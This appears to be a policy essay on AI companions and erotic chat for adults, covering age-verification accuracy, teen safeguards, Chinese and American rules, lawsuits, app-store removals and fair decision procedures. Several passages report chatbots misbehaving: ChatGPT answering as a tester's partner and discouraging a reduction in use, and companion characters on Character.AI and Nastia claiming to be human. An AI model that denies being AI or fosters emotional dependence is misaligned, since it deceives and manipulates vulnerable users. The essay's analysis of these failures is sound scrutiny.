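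Critics think the Australian trial was too optimistic. The Free Speech Union of Australia, which campaigns against restrictions on speech, re-analysed the data and claims that one recommended system would treat more than 40 percent of 10-year-olds as over 16. The group has an interest in finding failures, but a figure that high would be hard to reconcile with the trial's good averages, so the trial's organisers should answer it in detail.

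| Method | Reported accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Typed date of birth | Depends on honesty | Anyone can lie |
| Age prediction (OpenAI) | About 12 percent of minors taken for adults at one point | Unnamed sources; OpenAI's January post gives no rate |
| Face estimation | Best average error 1.3 to 1.5 years in the Australian trial | Unreliable within two or three years of the limit |
| Face estimation with a pass mark of 25 | 1.7 percent of minors passed, for the best algorithm | Most young adults need another check |
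| Identity document | Depends on catching forged and borrowed documents | Privacy, and adults without documents |

### Twelve million minors

A small percentage can mean many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users. The Journal article that Hindustan Times republished says ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If age prediction took 12 percent of them for adults, then

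0.12 × 100 million = 12 million minors treated as adults.

The 12 million figure doesn't predict how many minors would have had erotic chats, because it reflects one stage of development and many minors would not have asked for such content. OpenAI also gives the restricted version to users who say they are under 18, so the number would be smaller if the 12 percent applied only to those who lied about their age. A tenth of 12 million would still be 1.2 million children.

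The Next Web reports an error rate of about 10 percent and takes it to mean that one in ten users could be misclassified. The two figures may measure different things, since the 12 percent is a share of minors and the 10 percent seems to be a share of all users.

To see the trade-off, suppose ChatGPT also has 800 million adult users and wrongly restricts 5 percent of them. These figures are invented. The result is

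0.05 × 800 million = 40 million adults treated as minors.

The error rate for adults is less than half the rate for minors, but the errors affect more than three times as many adults as minors because there are so many more adults. The restricted version would contain 88 million minors and 40 million adults, so nearly a third of its users would be there by mistake.

OpenAI could catch more minors by treating more doubtful accounts as under 18. Suppose this halved the number of minors it missed, to 6 million, but doubled the number of adults it restricted, to 80 million. The company would then restrict nearly seven more adults for each additional minor it caught. Engineers can measure that ratio, but they can't determine whether it is acceptable. An adult restricted by mistake can appeal within minutes, whereas a 14-year-old in an adult account has little reason to report the error.

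Combining methods would help. If the 12 million minors whom age prediction missed all tried to turn on erotic chat and had to pass the best face check with a 25-year threshold, about 204,000 (1.7 percent) would get through. This assumes that the two checks fail independently. They probably don't, because a teenager who seems older online may look older too. A teenager could also have an older brother take the face check for him. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises or other tricks.

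### The price of proving it

Stricter age checks burden adults. Soon after OpenAI introduced age prediction, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teenage version of ChatGPT and disliked having to give personal details to get out.

An adult in that position can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Nobody has to verify their age to keep using the restricted version. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and OpenAI never receives it. OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an estimated age. It could ask for less, because an adult setting requires knowing only whether the user is an adult.

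Such promises reduce the danger but don't remove it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor that reviewed age appeals might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The Australian trial also found that some providers were building tools that would let police and regulators retrace a person's age checks, according to a Biometric Update report on the trial's preliminary findings.

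For erotic chat, the worst outcome would be a leak that linked names to sexual fantasies. A married teacher might not worry about the risk, but a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality could face prison. People like him may most need a private place to talk, yet they have the strongest reason not to prove their age.

This is a good argument for checking age when someone turns on the adult setting instead of when they first enter the service. Only people who want erotic content would then have to give up any privacy. But passing the check would itself reveal that someone wanted the adult setting. An outside verifier could avoid this by issuing a general proof of adulthood without learning where the person will use it.

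### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised to move users into this version automatically if its system estimated that they were under 18. The teen version should avoid romantic language, discourage emotional dependence and never imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can receive alerts about dangerous conversations.

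Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and on 7 October it rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. However, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both sets of tests.

Companionship was harder to restrict. ChatGPT turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were the tester's partner. It told a tester whose friends were worried about how much they talked to it, "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same answer it had given before the launch. Common Sense Media separately noted that the personalisation menu lets teenagers make the chatbot friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. Friendliness runs through the whole conversation, so a filter can't recognise it as easily as a request for a kiss.

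ChatGPT's age checks did badly in a seven-day test. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then posed as young adolescents in about 1,000 prompts across more than 160 chats. They discussed puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies, but the accounts were never moved to the teenage version. The test used too few accounts to estimate an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term habits. Still, it is hard to see why OpenAI would leave an account on the adult version after the user says she is 13.

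The dispute since then has mostly been about alerts to parents. Common Sense Media's testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI told Marketplace that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026). It had told Common Sense Media that the controls take about three hours to become fully active after accounts are linked. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than that and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusion.

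OpenAI's explanation could account for some of the missing alerts, but not for those on accounts linked for longer. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that the company also blamed a possible technical fault. Neither explanation covers why the adult accounts never changed. According to the article, the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that ran the tests, which makes it harder to dismiss the findings as a rival's attack.

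The comparison before and after the launch is less reliable. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline when one was needed fell from 33 to 23 percent, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. Common Sense Media acknowledges this and says it did not measure how often its reviewers agreed.

Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, hopes OpenAI will share its data with outside researchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The most useful data for deciding on adult settings would be the share of minors that age prediction misclassifies as adults and the share of adults it misclassifies as minors, with separate figures for 16- and 17-year-olds.

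## Laws, courts and app stores that decide for the developer

While Common Sense Media could only publish a damning report on ChatGPT for Teens, legislators, courts, app stores and payment companies can force OpenAI to make changes. If they settled what a chatbot may do with adults as well as teenagers, a developer could simply follow their rules.

### What China's rules require

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules for services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect on 15 July. *China bans romantic relationships with AI companions* (Hutchinson, 2026), published that day, said the new laws would forbid relationships with AI.

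Article 14 forbids companies to offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors, according to a translation of all 32 articles by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. The headline is wrong about adults, because no article forbids companies to offer them virtual partners. No article punishes users either. China's state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also described the ban as one on partners for minors. Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for the elderly.

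Article 8 prohibits obscene and pornographic content for everyone, so a Chinese company may offer adults an AI girlfriend but may not let it write sexually explicit scenes.

The rules also limit how a company may run an adult's relationship with a chatbot. Article 8 forbids "excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependency or addiction" in ways that damage their real relationships, as translated in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the company must stop the service without keeping the user talking, which rules out goodbyes that make the user feel guilty. If a user's life seems to be in danger, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

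OpenAI chose a similar limit on companionship for its own models, but in China every provider must observe one. Nobody has defined how much catering is excessive. Companies must file safety assessments covering matters such as crisis response and hours of use, but Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) points out that emotional dependence is not a category of its own. Chinese legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) also think the rules need clearer definitions. They argue that the rules identify vulnerable people too crudely and should take a user's mental condition into account. That might protect more people at risk, but companies would have to assess every companion user's mental health.

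The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much greater threat to a large business.

### Companions lost without a ban

Many Chinese adults lost their AI companions anyway. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest consumer AI apps, gave users less than two weeks' notice before closing the custom characters they had built. Tencent's app Yuanbao had already closed its custom characters on 30 June. Some of these characters imitated dead relatives, and others had been users' lovers for years. Just Security reports that some parents were relieved.

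Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied how people discussed the closures on RedNote, a Chinese social network. They searched for posts from 10 April to 10 August and used a language model to pick out 1,556 relevant ones. They drew a varied random sample of 120, but 31 of these had disappeared by the time the researchers collected the discussions. That left 89 posts with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, which they coded by hand. They paraphrased the comments to protect privacy.

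Some users moved their companion to another service by copying its personality and old conversations, but the result often seemed like a stranger. One user felt they had lost their lover a second time. Others tried to rebuild companions on their own computers, which required equipment and skills that many lacked. Users shared tools and instructions for saving conversations, but argued about tactics. When some Doubao users called for bad reviews of Maoxiang, a companion app with the same owner, Maoxiang's users objected that this would endanger their companions.

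Some users blamed the government, while others suspected that companies were using the rules as an excuse to drop an unprofitable service. ByteDance, which owns both Doubao and Maoxiang, kept Maoxiang open and directed Doubao's users there. This suggests that companies could comply without closing a service, but the two services may have had different safeguards. Yuan and colleagues rightly decline to infer the companies' motives from users' theories.

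Many of the users' proposals would have kept the protections for minors. Users wanted adults to choose their companion's role, and they suggested time reminders and limits on particular functions instead of complete removal. They also asked for longer notice, full copies of their data, read-only access to old conversations, help with moving and a way to appeal. One user would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if established relationships could continue.

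The study can't show how common these views were. It covers one social network, some commenters may never have had a companion, and 14 of the 34 sampled posts from after the closures had disappeared. But some of the requests are practical whatever the majority thinks. The rules already require companies to give notice and let users copy their conversations, but they don't set a minimum notice period or require a format that another service could use. Doubao promised to keep old conversations readable until 15 October, whereas Qwen announced that access would end with the service. Regulators could require the longer period without taking a position on AI romance.

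### American laws

American legislators have concentrated on children, suicide and disclosure. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a protocol to stop the companion from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and have safeguards against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer.

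Neither law prevents an adult from having an AI partner or reading erotica. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University (2026) compared these laws with a draft of China's rules. She concluded that American legislators let users decide what form a relationship with an AI takes and intervene only in extreme cases, while Chinese regulators try to build social values into the product.

Laws passed in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 add protections against specific forms of manipulation, such as messages in which the chatbot acts abandoned, but only for minors. The limit is odd because the experiments that showed how well such tactics work were done on adults.

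Stricter proposals have met more resistance. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to restrict minors' access to companion chatbots, warning that it might keep them from using such tools at all. The same month, U.S. senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act. MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* (2025) reports that the act would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose products solicit or generate sexual content with minors. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children from such chatbots, but nearly a year later its inquiry had produced no rule or enforcement action.

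Disclosure may be harder than it sounds. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. A character on Character.AI said she was, and one on the app Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while Pi correctly described itself as AI. Phillips reports only a handful of conversations. A notice elsewhere on the screen might satisfy the law, but it does little good if the character keeps denying that it is AI.

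### Images and text

Governments acted faster over images. In January 2026, people were using xAI's Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people. European Union legislators later amended their AI law to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, and the bans apply from 2 December 2026.

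Countries with very different sexual politics could agree because these images fall under the settled prohibitions. Their agreement is therefore little evidence of how they would treat an adult's love story about an invented character. A ban on imagery does not cover that story, or even the written copy of Vanniall that Muse produced. Britain's Online Safety Act likewise exempts text-only material from its age checks for online pornography. There are good reasons to treat text more leniently, since nobody has to undress to make it and no one can mistake it for a photograph. But those reasons concern the people depicted, so they don't address worries about the reader.

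### Lawsuits and a bankruptcy

Courts usually act after something has gone wrong. A person who sues a chatbot company for an injury generally has to show that the company was careless or its product was defective, and that this contributed to the injury. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the Florida mother's lawsuit against Character.AI to proceed. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but the judge was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage.

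CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that in early 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle several lawsuits from families whose children had died or harmed themselves. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) puts the number at five. A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial, but because no jury decided these claims, other developers didn't learn which features a court would have found defective.

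State governments have sued as well. In January, Kentucky accused Character.AI of preying on children, and in May, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The New York attorney general alleges that an account registered to a 14-year-old gained access to sexual roleplay and instructions for making weapons, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24. OpenAI faces lawsuits from families and several states, and California joined them on 16 November.

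Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its court filing, the owner estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The company kept the chatbots running while it looked for a buyer, but said it would close the platform if nobody wanted to continue it.

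Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", so the lawsuits were probably one cause among several. The company had also stopped under-18s from chatting freely with its characters, and must have lost some of its audience as a result. Meta, a larger company, is still operating after a jury and a court in New Mexico ordered it to pay a total of $942 million this year over harm to young users of its social networks. It is challenging the rulings. Liability can therefore close a small company while leaving a large one in business, regardless of which has the more dangerous product.

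The bankruptcy also created a risk for users, because Character.AI's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts in connection with a sale. Users can delete their accounts, but someone who confided in a character two years ago may not know that the company is for sale.

Courts are unlikely to settle the dispute over adults. Someone who enjoys erotic chat has no injury to sue over, and someone who gradually stopped seeing friends would struggle to prove that a chatbot was the cause. But the threat of lawsuits can still affect what companies offer adults, because a company's lawyers may advise it to refuse anything that would look bad to a jury, even if no judge has found it harmful.

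### Apple and the card companies

On 25 November 2026, ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that characters on the companion app Talkie had sent sexual and abusive messages to children, including a 12-year-old girl. Apple then removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide (Singh, 2026, *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns*). Talkie had about 11 million monthly users.

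The age rating did little to protect minors. Apple and Google both rated Talkie 18+, but users only had to state their age when they registered. Talkie's minimum age was 14 or 16, depending on the country, so the company openly accepted users whom the stores' rating excluded.

MiniMax, the Shanghai company that makes Talkie, also runs Xingye, a similar app for the Chinese market. China's rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they apply to Xingye but apparently not to Talkie abroad. Yuan and colleagues report that Xingye's mode for minors offers fewer characters and closes from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. MiniMax evidently knew how to build stronger protections, but children outside China had to rely on journalists and Apple for protection.

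Apple acted within days, whereas a court might have taken years. Few people would object to that speed when children were receiving abusive messages, but the removal also affected every adult who used the app on an iPhone. Apple's published guidelines also forbid apps with "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" intended to arouse, which would cover much erotic text for adults. Enforcement is uneven. In January 2026 three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok over the undressing images, but both apps stayed in the stores.

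Payment companies have similar power. Visa and Mastercard cut off Pornhub in December 2020 after reports that it hosted videos of abuse. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games, including games about invented characters, under pressure from payment companies. A companion app that sells subscriptions would struggle to survive without card payments. Card companies may only be protecting their reputations, but they are unelected, and an author who loses her income because of their rules may never learn which rule she broke.

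### The rules compared

The table leaves out the settled prohibitions and general obscenity laws.

| Place | Minors | Adult romance | Adult erotic text | Disclosure | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No virtual partners or relatives | Allowed, but companies may not induce dependence | Banned | Users must know it is AI; reminder every two hours | Intervene and call a guardian or emergency contact |
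| California | Break reminders and safeguards against explicit material | Not restricted | Not restricted | Required if a reasonable person could be misled | Protocol against harmful content |
| New York | No separate rule in the companion law | Not restricted | Not restricted | Reminders that it is a computer | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer to crisis services |
| Oregon and Washington, from January 2027 | Limits on manipulation and sexual content | Not restricted | Not restricted | Required | Duties to prevent suicide and self-harm |
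| European Union | No exploiting a user's age in ways likely to cause serious harm | No specific rule | Left to member states | Required unless obvious | No specific rule for companions |

### Is it enough to follow the law?

The best argument for letting the state decide is that voters can remove legislators but not the executives of OpenAI or Meta. Legislation can also solve a problem no company can solve alone. An app that lets users leave without pleading with them to stay may lose money to one that makes them feel guilty, and a law that binds both removes that disadvantage. Just Security argues that the United States should go further and regulate emotional dependence directly, for adults as well as children, before products reach the public.

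Defenders of free expression reply that a government with the power to decide which conversations are good for adults will use it on more than manipulative chatbots. The clause of China's rules that bans pornography also bans content that opposes the socialist system or promotes "historical nihilism", a label the authorities use for unwelcome accounts of the past. Developers can also face much heavier penalties than the fines in the new rules. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of the companion app Alien Chat to prison for producing obscene material for profit. The app's characters had written explicit messages. The developers appealed.

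This objection is strongest against bans on what adults may read or write. It is much weaker against a rule that a chatbot must stop when the user says goodnight, because that rule restricts a sales tactic without suppressing any opinion. A rule against "excessively catering to users" falls in between, since an official could treat almost any affectionate message as a violation.

The democratic argument also depends on where the law was made. China's regulators published a draft and invited comments by email and post until 25 January 2026, according to the notice republished by Huanqiu. That is more consultation than most developers offer, but Chinese citizens can't vote the regulators out for ignoring the comments. California's legislators do answer to voters, though not to the many people elsewhere who use products designed in California.

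Each government will insist on its own rules, so a developer that operates in many countries has to decide for itself how widely to apply each country's law. If it applies the strictest rule everywhere, one government can restrict people it doesn't represent, as Italy's ruling on Replika did. If it follows each country's law separately, it may have to treat gay users worse in some of them. It could leave those countries, but users there would lose the whole service.

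Most of the laws in the table set no rules for developers on erotic text for adults. OpenAI and Meta are both based in California and subject to the same state and federal laws, yet they have opposite policies on it. California's companion law doesn't require either company to change its policy.

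## Fair procedures for people who will go on disagreeing

The law allows OpenAI and Meta to reach opposite decisions about whether adults may receive erotic text from a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Whatever a company decides, some informed and sincere people will think it is wrong, and argument is unlikely to persuade all of them. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make decisions in this situation. Most aim for a decision that the losing side can accept while still disagreeing with it.

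### Reasons that other people could accept

John Rawls thought that citizens who use the power of the state over one another owe each other reasons that people with different religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. Philosophers call this public justification. A law against pornography based only on Catholic teaching would fail this test because a reasonable atheist has no cause to accept that teaching, but a law based on harm to children could pass. People can support the same rule for different deeper reasons. A Catholic might support a rule against deceiving chatbot users because lying is a sin, and a utilitarian because deceived users end up worse off. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

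Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies Rawls's approach to AI. Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that even a developer who had found the true moral theory couldn't persuade everyone of it, so building it into a powerful system would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He thinks developers should look for principles that people with different values would regard as fair. Developers might draw these principles from human rights, from a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they are, or from votes and discussion.

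Human rights settle only part of the question about erotic text. Rights to privacy and free expression give Carol, who thinks adults may choose their own companions, strong grounds to object if the police seize her erotic stories. But these rights mainly restrict governments and don't entitle her to have a company write the stories. Ethical codes for AI help even less. As Gabriel notes, a 2019 review of 84 codes found broad agreement on principles such as fairness and privacy, but much less on what they meant. Carol and Dennis, who thinks simulated intimacy is wrong in itself, could both sign a promise to respect human dignity, even if she took it to mean that nobody should supervise her fantasies and he thought it ruled out selling simulated sex.

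Rawls's thought experiment leads to a more definite answer. He asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. You might turn out to be a novelist, a Catholic father, a gay man with nobody to confide in, someone prone to dependence or a 15-year-old using his brother's account. You would probably reject a chatbot that wrote explicit scenes by default, because that would put the last two at risk and only save the others from having to change a setting.

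It is harder to say whether you would accept a switch. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would want safety and human control, and might give priority to whoever ends up worst off. The worst off could be the dependent user or the gay man for whom a chatbot is the only safe outlet. To decide, you would need to know how many people erotic chat harms and how badly, which nobody has measured. The veil therefore supports a cautious default more clearly than a ban.

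### What a private company owes

Rawls was writing about the state. A church doesn't have to justify its rules to people outside it, and a company might claim the same freedom.

In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argues that AI systems must meet a standard of public justification when they help to run society's main institutions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) extends this demand to private companies that control what people can say and find out, because the public experiences that control as something close to government. On this view, a company doesn't gain the authority to govern people just by making a product they find useful.

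A company's obligations probably depend on what people lose when it refuses a request. Refusing to give medical facts about sex, for example, would need a better reason than refusing to write a sex scene that other chatbots will write. Distaste may be a good enough reason for a small publisher, but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI owes the public an honest explanation of its rule on erotica, even though it doesn't have to write erotica for every adult.

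### Whose claims count

Developers often say that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. If a user asks for an explicit scene, helpfulness favours writing it and harmlessness may favour refusing, and the slogan doesn't rank the two. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling criticise the slogan for this and make the more basic argument that developers have to justify a system's behaviour to everyone it affects, including people who never use it. They propose aligning AI with principles that come from fair processes and can vary with the context.

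The processes have to treat people's claims fairly, and wanting something is not enough to give a person a claim to it. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that a person has a claim to something when others owe it to her in particular, and that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies his theory to AI.

A minor has a strong claim to protection from erotic chat, and Vanniall has a claim against Muse offering strangers a compliant copy of her. An adult's claim to an explicit scene is weaker, although Altman arguably strengthened it by promising such scenes. Dennis's wish that Carol not read erotica may not be a claim at all. Gabriel, like Sen, warns against automatically counting people's preferences about others' private behaviour. A fair process would still have to hear Dennis's objection before rejecting it.

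Broome favoured lotteries when several people have equal claims to something they can't share, such as a kidney. Erotic text isn't scarce, so a lottery for it would make no sense. A company can satisfy several claims together by letting users turn erotic content on or off, checking their ages and forbidding characters copied from real people. It can't satisfy every claim fully, because stricter age checks protect teenagers better but reduce adults' privacy.

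Hearing everyone is slow and expensive, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems approximate the agreements that the people affected would reach. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts such shortcuts with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people have to take part in the discussion themselves. It also reports that language models still represent people poorly in debates about contested ethical questions. The performers who criticised Muse complained mainly that Meta allowed its software to do what it forbade them to do. A company guessing at their views could have missed this and expected them to oppose erotic chatbots.

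### Four conditions from health care

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a framework called accountability for reasonableness. *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces it to a 1997 article about American health insurers, private companies that had to make unpopular decisions affecting people's lives. Insurers can't pay for every treatment, and most people agree that the sickest patients should have some priority but disagree about how much. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains that Daniels considered theories of justice too general to settle such disputes. He therefore asked what would let patients who were denied coverage accept the insurer's authority to decide.

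He and Sabin set four conditions. The last column of the table applies them to OpenAI's decision to shelve adult mode.

| Condition | What it requires | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can find out the decision and the reasons for it | Partly met: the rule is public, but OpenAI explained the decision only in short statements to reporters |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people can agree that the reasons bear on the question | Partly met: the lack of evidence is relevant, but nobody outside knows how much investors' fears counted |
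| Revision and appeal | People can challenge the decision, and the company can change it | Mostly unmet: OpenAI can revise its rules, but users can't appeal to anyone independent |
| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the company meets the other three conditions | Unmet: the advisory council can't bind the company |

Meta would do no better with Muse, because the public learned about the instructions on sexual content from press reports, and Meta's spokespeople have answered only some of the objections.

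A company could meet most of these conditions without changing its policy. OpenAI, for example, could publish fuller reasons and let an outside panel hear complaints. Meta created a similar panel for Facebook and Instagram in 2020, the Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts.

The relevance condition is the hardest to apply. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes fair-minded people as those who seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Patients and insurers at least agree that health is good, but Carol and Dennis disagree about whether erotic chat is good for anyone. If the company rules out Dennis's belief that erotic chat degrades people because Carol can't accept his reasons, it has decided against him before the discussion starts. But if the company allows every sincere conviction, the condition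 excludes almost nothing.

Cost is also a different kind of reason for an insurer than for OpenAI. An insurer that pays for one patient's treatment has less money for another's, so other patients can see why cost matters. OpenAI could make a similar argument about the engineers it would need for adult mode, who might otherwise improve its protections for suicidal users. But sparing investors embarrassment before a stock market listing protects the company rather than its users.

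Companies may also consult the wrong people about relevance. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* assessed a programme to shorten waiting times and found that the programme had relied on experts without involving the public, so nobody could tell whether the public would have considered the same reasons relevant. OpenAI's council, chosen for its knowledge of wellbeing, had much the same limitation. Daniels and Sabin predicted that open procedures would make decisions more acceptable to the people affected. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets out a plan to study the framework in the English health service.

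### When a company is unsure what is right

Executives may be torn between Carol's view and Dennis's. Some philosophers recommend a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness, which treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. The executives would estimate how likely each moral view is to be correct, score each option by how good it would be if each view were correct, and choose the option with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities.

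In the invented example below, a company assigns a 50 percent probability to the view that adults' freedom comes first, 30 percent to the view that protecting vulnerable people comes first, and 20 percent to Dennis's view that simulated sex is degrading. Refusal scores zero under every view.

| Policy | Freedom (50%) | Protection (30%) | Degradation (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
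| Offer adults a switch | 8 | −5 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Permit by default | 10 | −20 | −12 | −3.4 |

The switch scores 0.5 × 8 − 0.3 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.5, so it narrowly passes. But the scores in different columns have no common unit, and nobody knows how to compare a loss of freedom, as a liberal sees it, with degradation, as Dennis sees it. Doubling Dennis's scores would lower the total to −1.5, and the company should then refuse. Even a view with only a 1 percent probability could decide the matter if the switch scored −1,000 under it.

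One fix is to rescale each column so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. The switch then gets about 0.66 and the other two policies 0.5 each, and doubling Dennis's original scores changes nothing. But this gives the view that erotica is a minor matter the same stakes as the view that it is a grave evil. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord prefer to equalise the spread of each column's scores around its average, which also requires a judgment about how much influence each view deserves.

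Nick Bostrom suggested a moral parliament in 2009, partly to avoid such comparisons. In this imagined parliament, each view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, which gives small groups something to bargain with.

With 100 delegates, this company's parliament would start with a tie, because the 50 freedom delegates prefer permission and the other 50 prefer refusal. The freedom delegates score the switch at 8 and an even chance of permission or refusal at 5 (half of 10), so they would choose the switch. The 30 protection delegates would too, since they score the switch at −5 and the even chance at −10. The 20 delegates who share Dennis's view would choose the even chance, which they score at −6, over the switch, which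 they score at −10. The switch wins by 80 votes to 20, without anyone having to compare one view's scores with another's.

Both methods can help executives think, but neither justifies their decision to anyone else. The company chose the probabilities, and Dennis would have given his own view far more than 20 percent. People who are confident in different moral views have no reason to accept a result that depends on how confident someone else is. Gabriel makes this objection to using such methods for AI.

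### When splitting the difference is principled

People can compromise without agreeing on probabilities. In *Splitting the Difference* (1990), Martin Benjamin argued that they can also compromise on moral questions without losing their integrity. He thought the case for compromise was strongest when the facts are uncertain, the question is morally complex, resources are scarce, a decision can't wait and the parties have to keep living or working together. The question about erotic text meets the first two conditions. But OpenAI can delay its decision, as it has since March, although delay leaves its ban in place and so favours Dennis.

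The middle position also has to make sense. Ronald Dworkin criticised "checkerboard" laws, such as one that would allow abortion only to women born in even-numbered years. Such a law gives each side half of what it wants but treats women differently for no reason. A rule that let a chatbot write explicit scenes only on weekdays would be arbitrary in the same way. Britain found a better compromise on human embryo research. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing it for up to 14 days after fertilisation, about when the first trace of a nervous system begins to form. Parliament adopted that limit in 1990. Many people who opposed all such research were still unhappy, but the limit responded to a concern about what an embryo becomes.

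OpenAI's plan to allow erotic text but not erotic images was a compromise of this better kind, because people can mistake a fake image for a photograph of someone real. The train story in OpenAI's Model Spec is a less successful compromise, because explicitness was only part of what the novelist and Dennis disagreed about. The novelist gets an incomplete scene, and Dennis can still complain that the company writes stories meant to arouse.

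The philosopher Simon May doubts that moral disagreement by itself gives anyone a reason to compromise. In his view, the good reasons to compromise are practical, such as keeping the peace or avoiding a worse defeat. If he is right, Dennis might accept a switch because he can't get a ban, but he wouldn't owe Carol that concession merely because she disagrees with him. The company's position is different because it has to serve both of them and neither has authorized it to choose between them.

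### What makes a relationship appropriate

Another approach is to ask what would make a relationship between a person and an assistant wrong. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues set only minimum requirements and leave each person to decide what else to want from AI. They draw on four values that matter in relationships between people: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They also point out that the developer is a third party to every relationship between a person and an assistant.

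They don't discuss erotic text, but their values help distinguish two cases. A novelist who asks for one love scene has hardly any relationship with the assistant. A man who returns every night to an erotic AI partner that never disagrees with him raises all four concerns.

He may enjoy the conversations, but if their burdens consistently outweigh their benefits, Manzini and colleagues would presume that the relationship is inappropriate. Like the counsellor Michael Salas, they worry about the effect on human relationships, and they quote a Replika user who liked not having to deal with a partner's family or friends: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want". *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests, more hopefully, that anxious or isolated people might practise with a chatbot and then form healthier human relationships. Each prediction may be true for some people.

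Manzini and colleagues borrow three tests for autonomy from medical ethics. The person must be able to consent, choose freely and know the relevant facts. Accepting the terms at sign-up may not be enough, since users become attached later. A company could ask for consent again after some months of nightly use and tell users how much time they have spent. Manzini and colleagues also say that developers should not deliberately design assistants to create emotional dependence.

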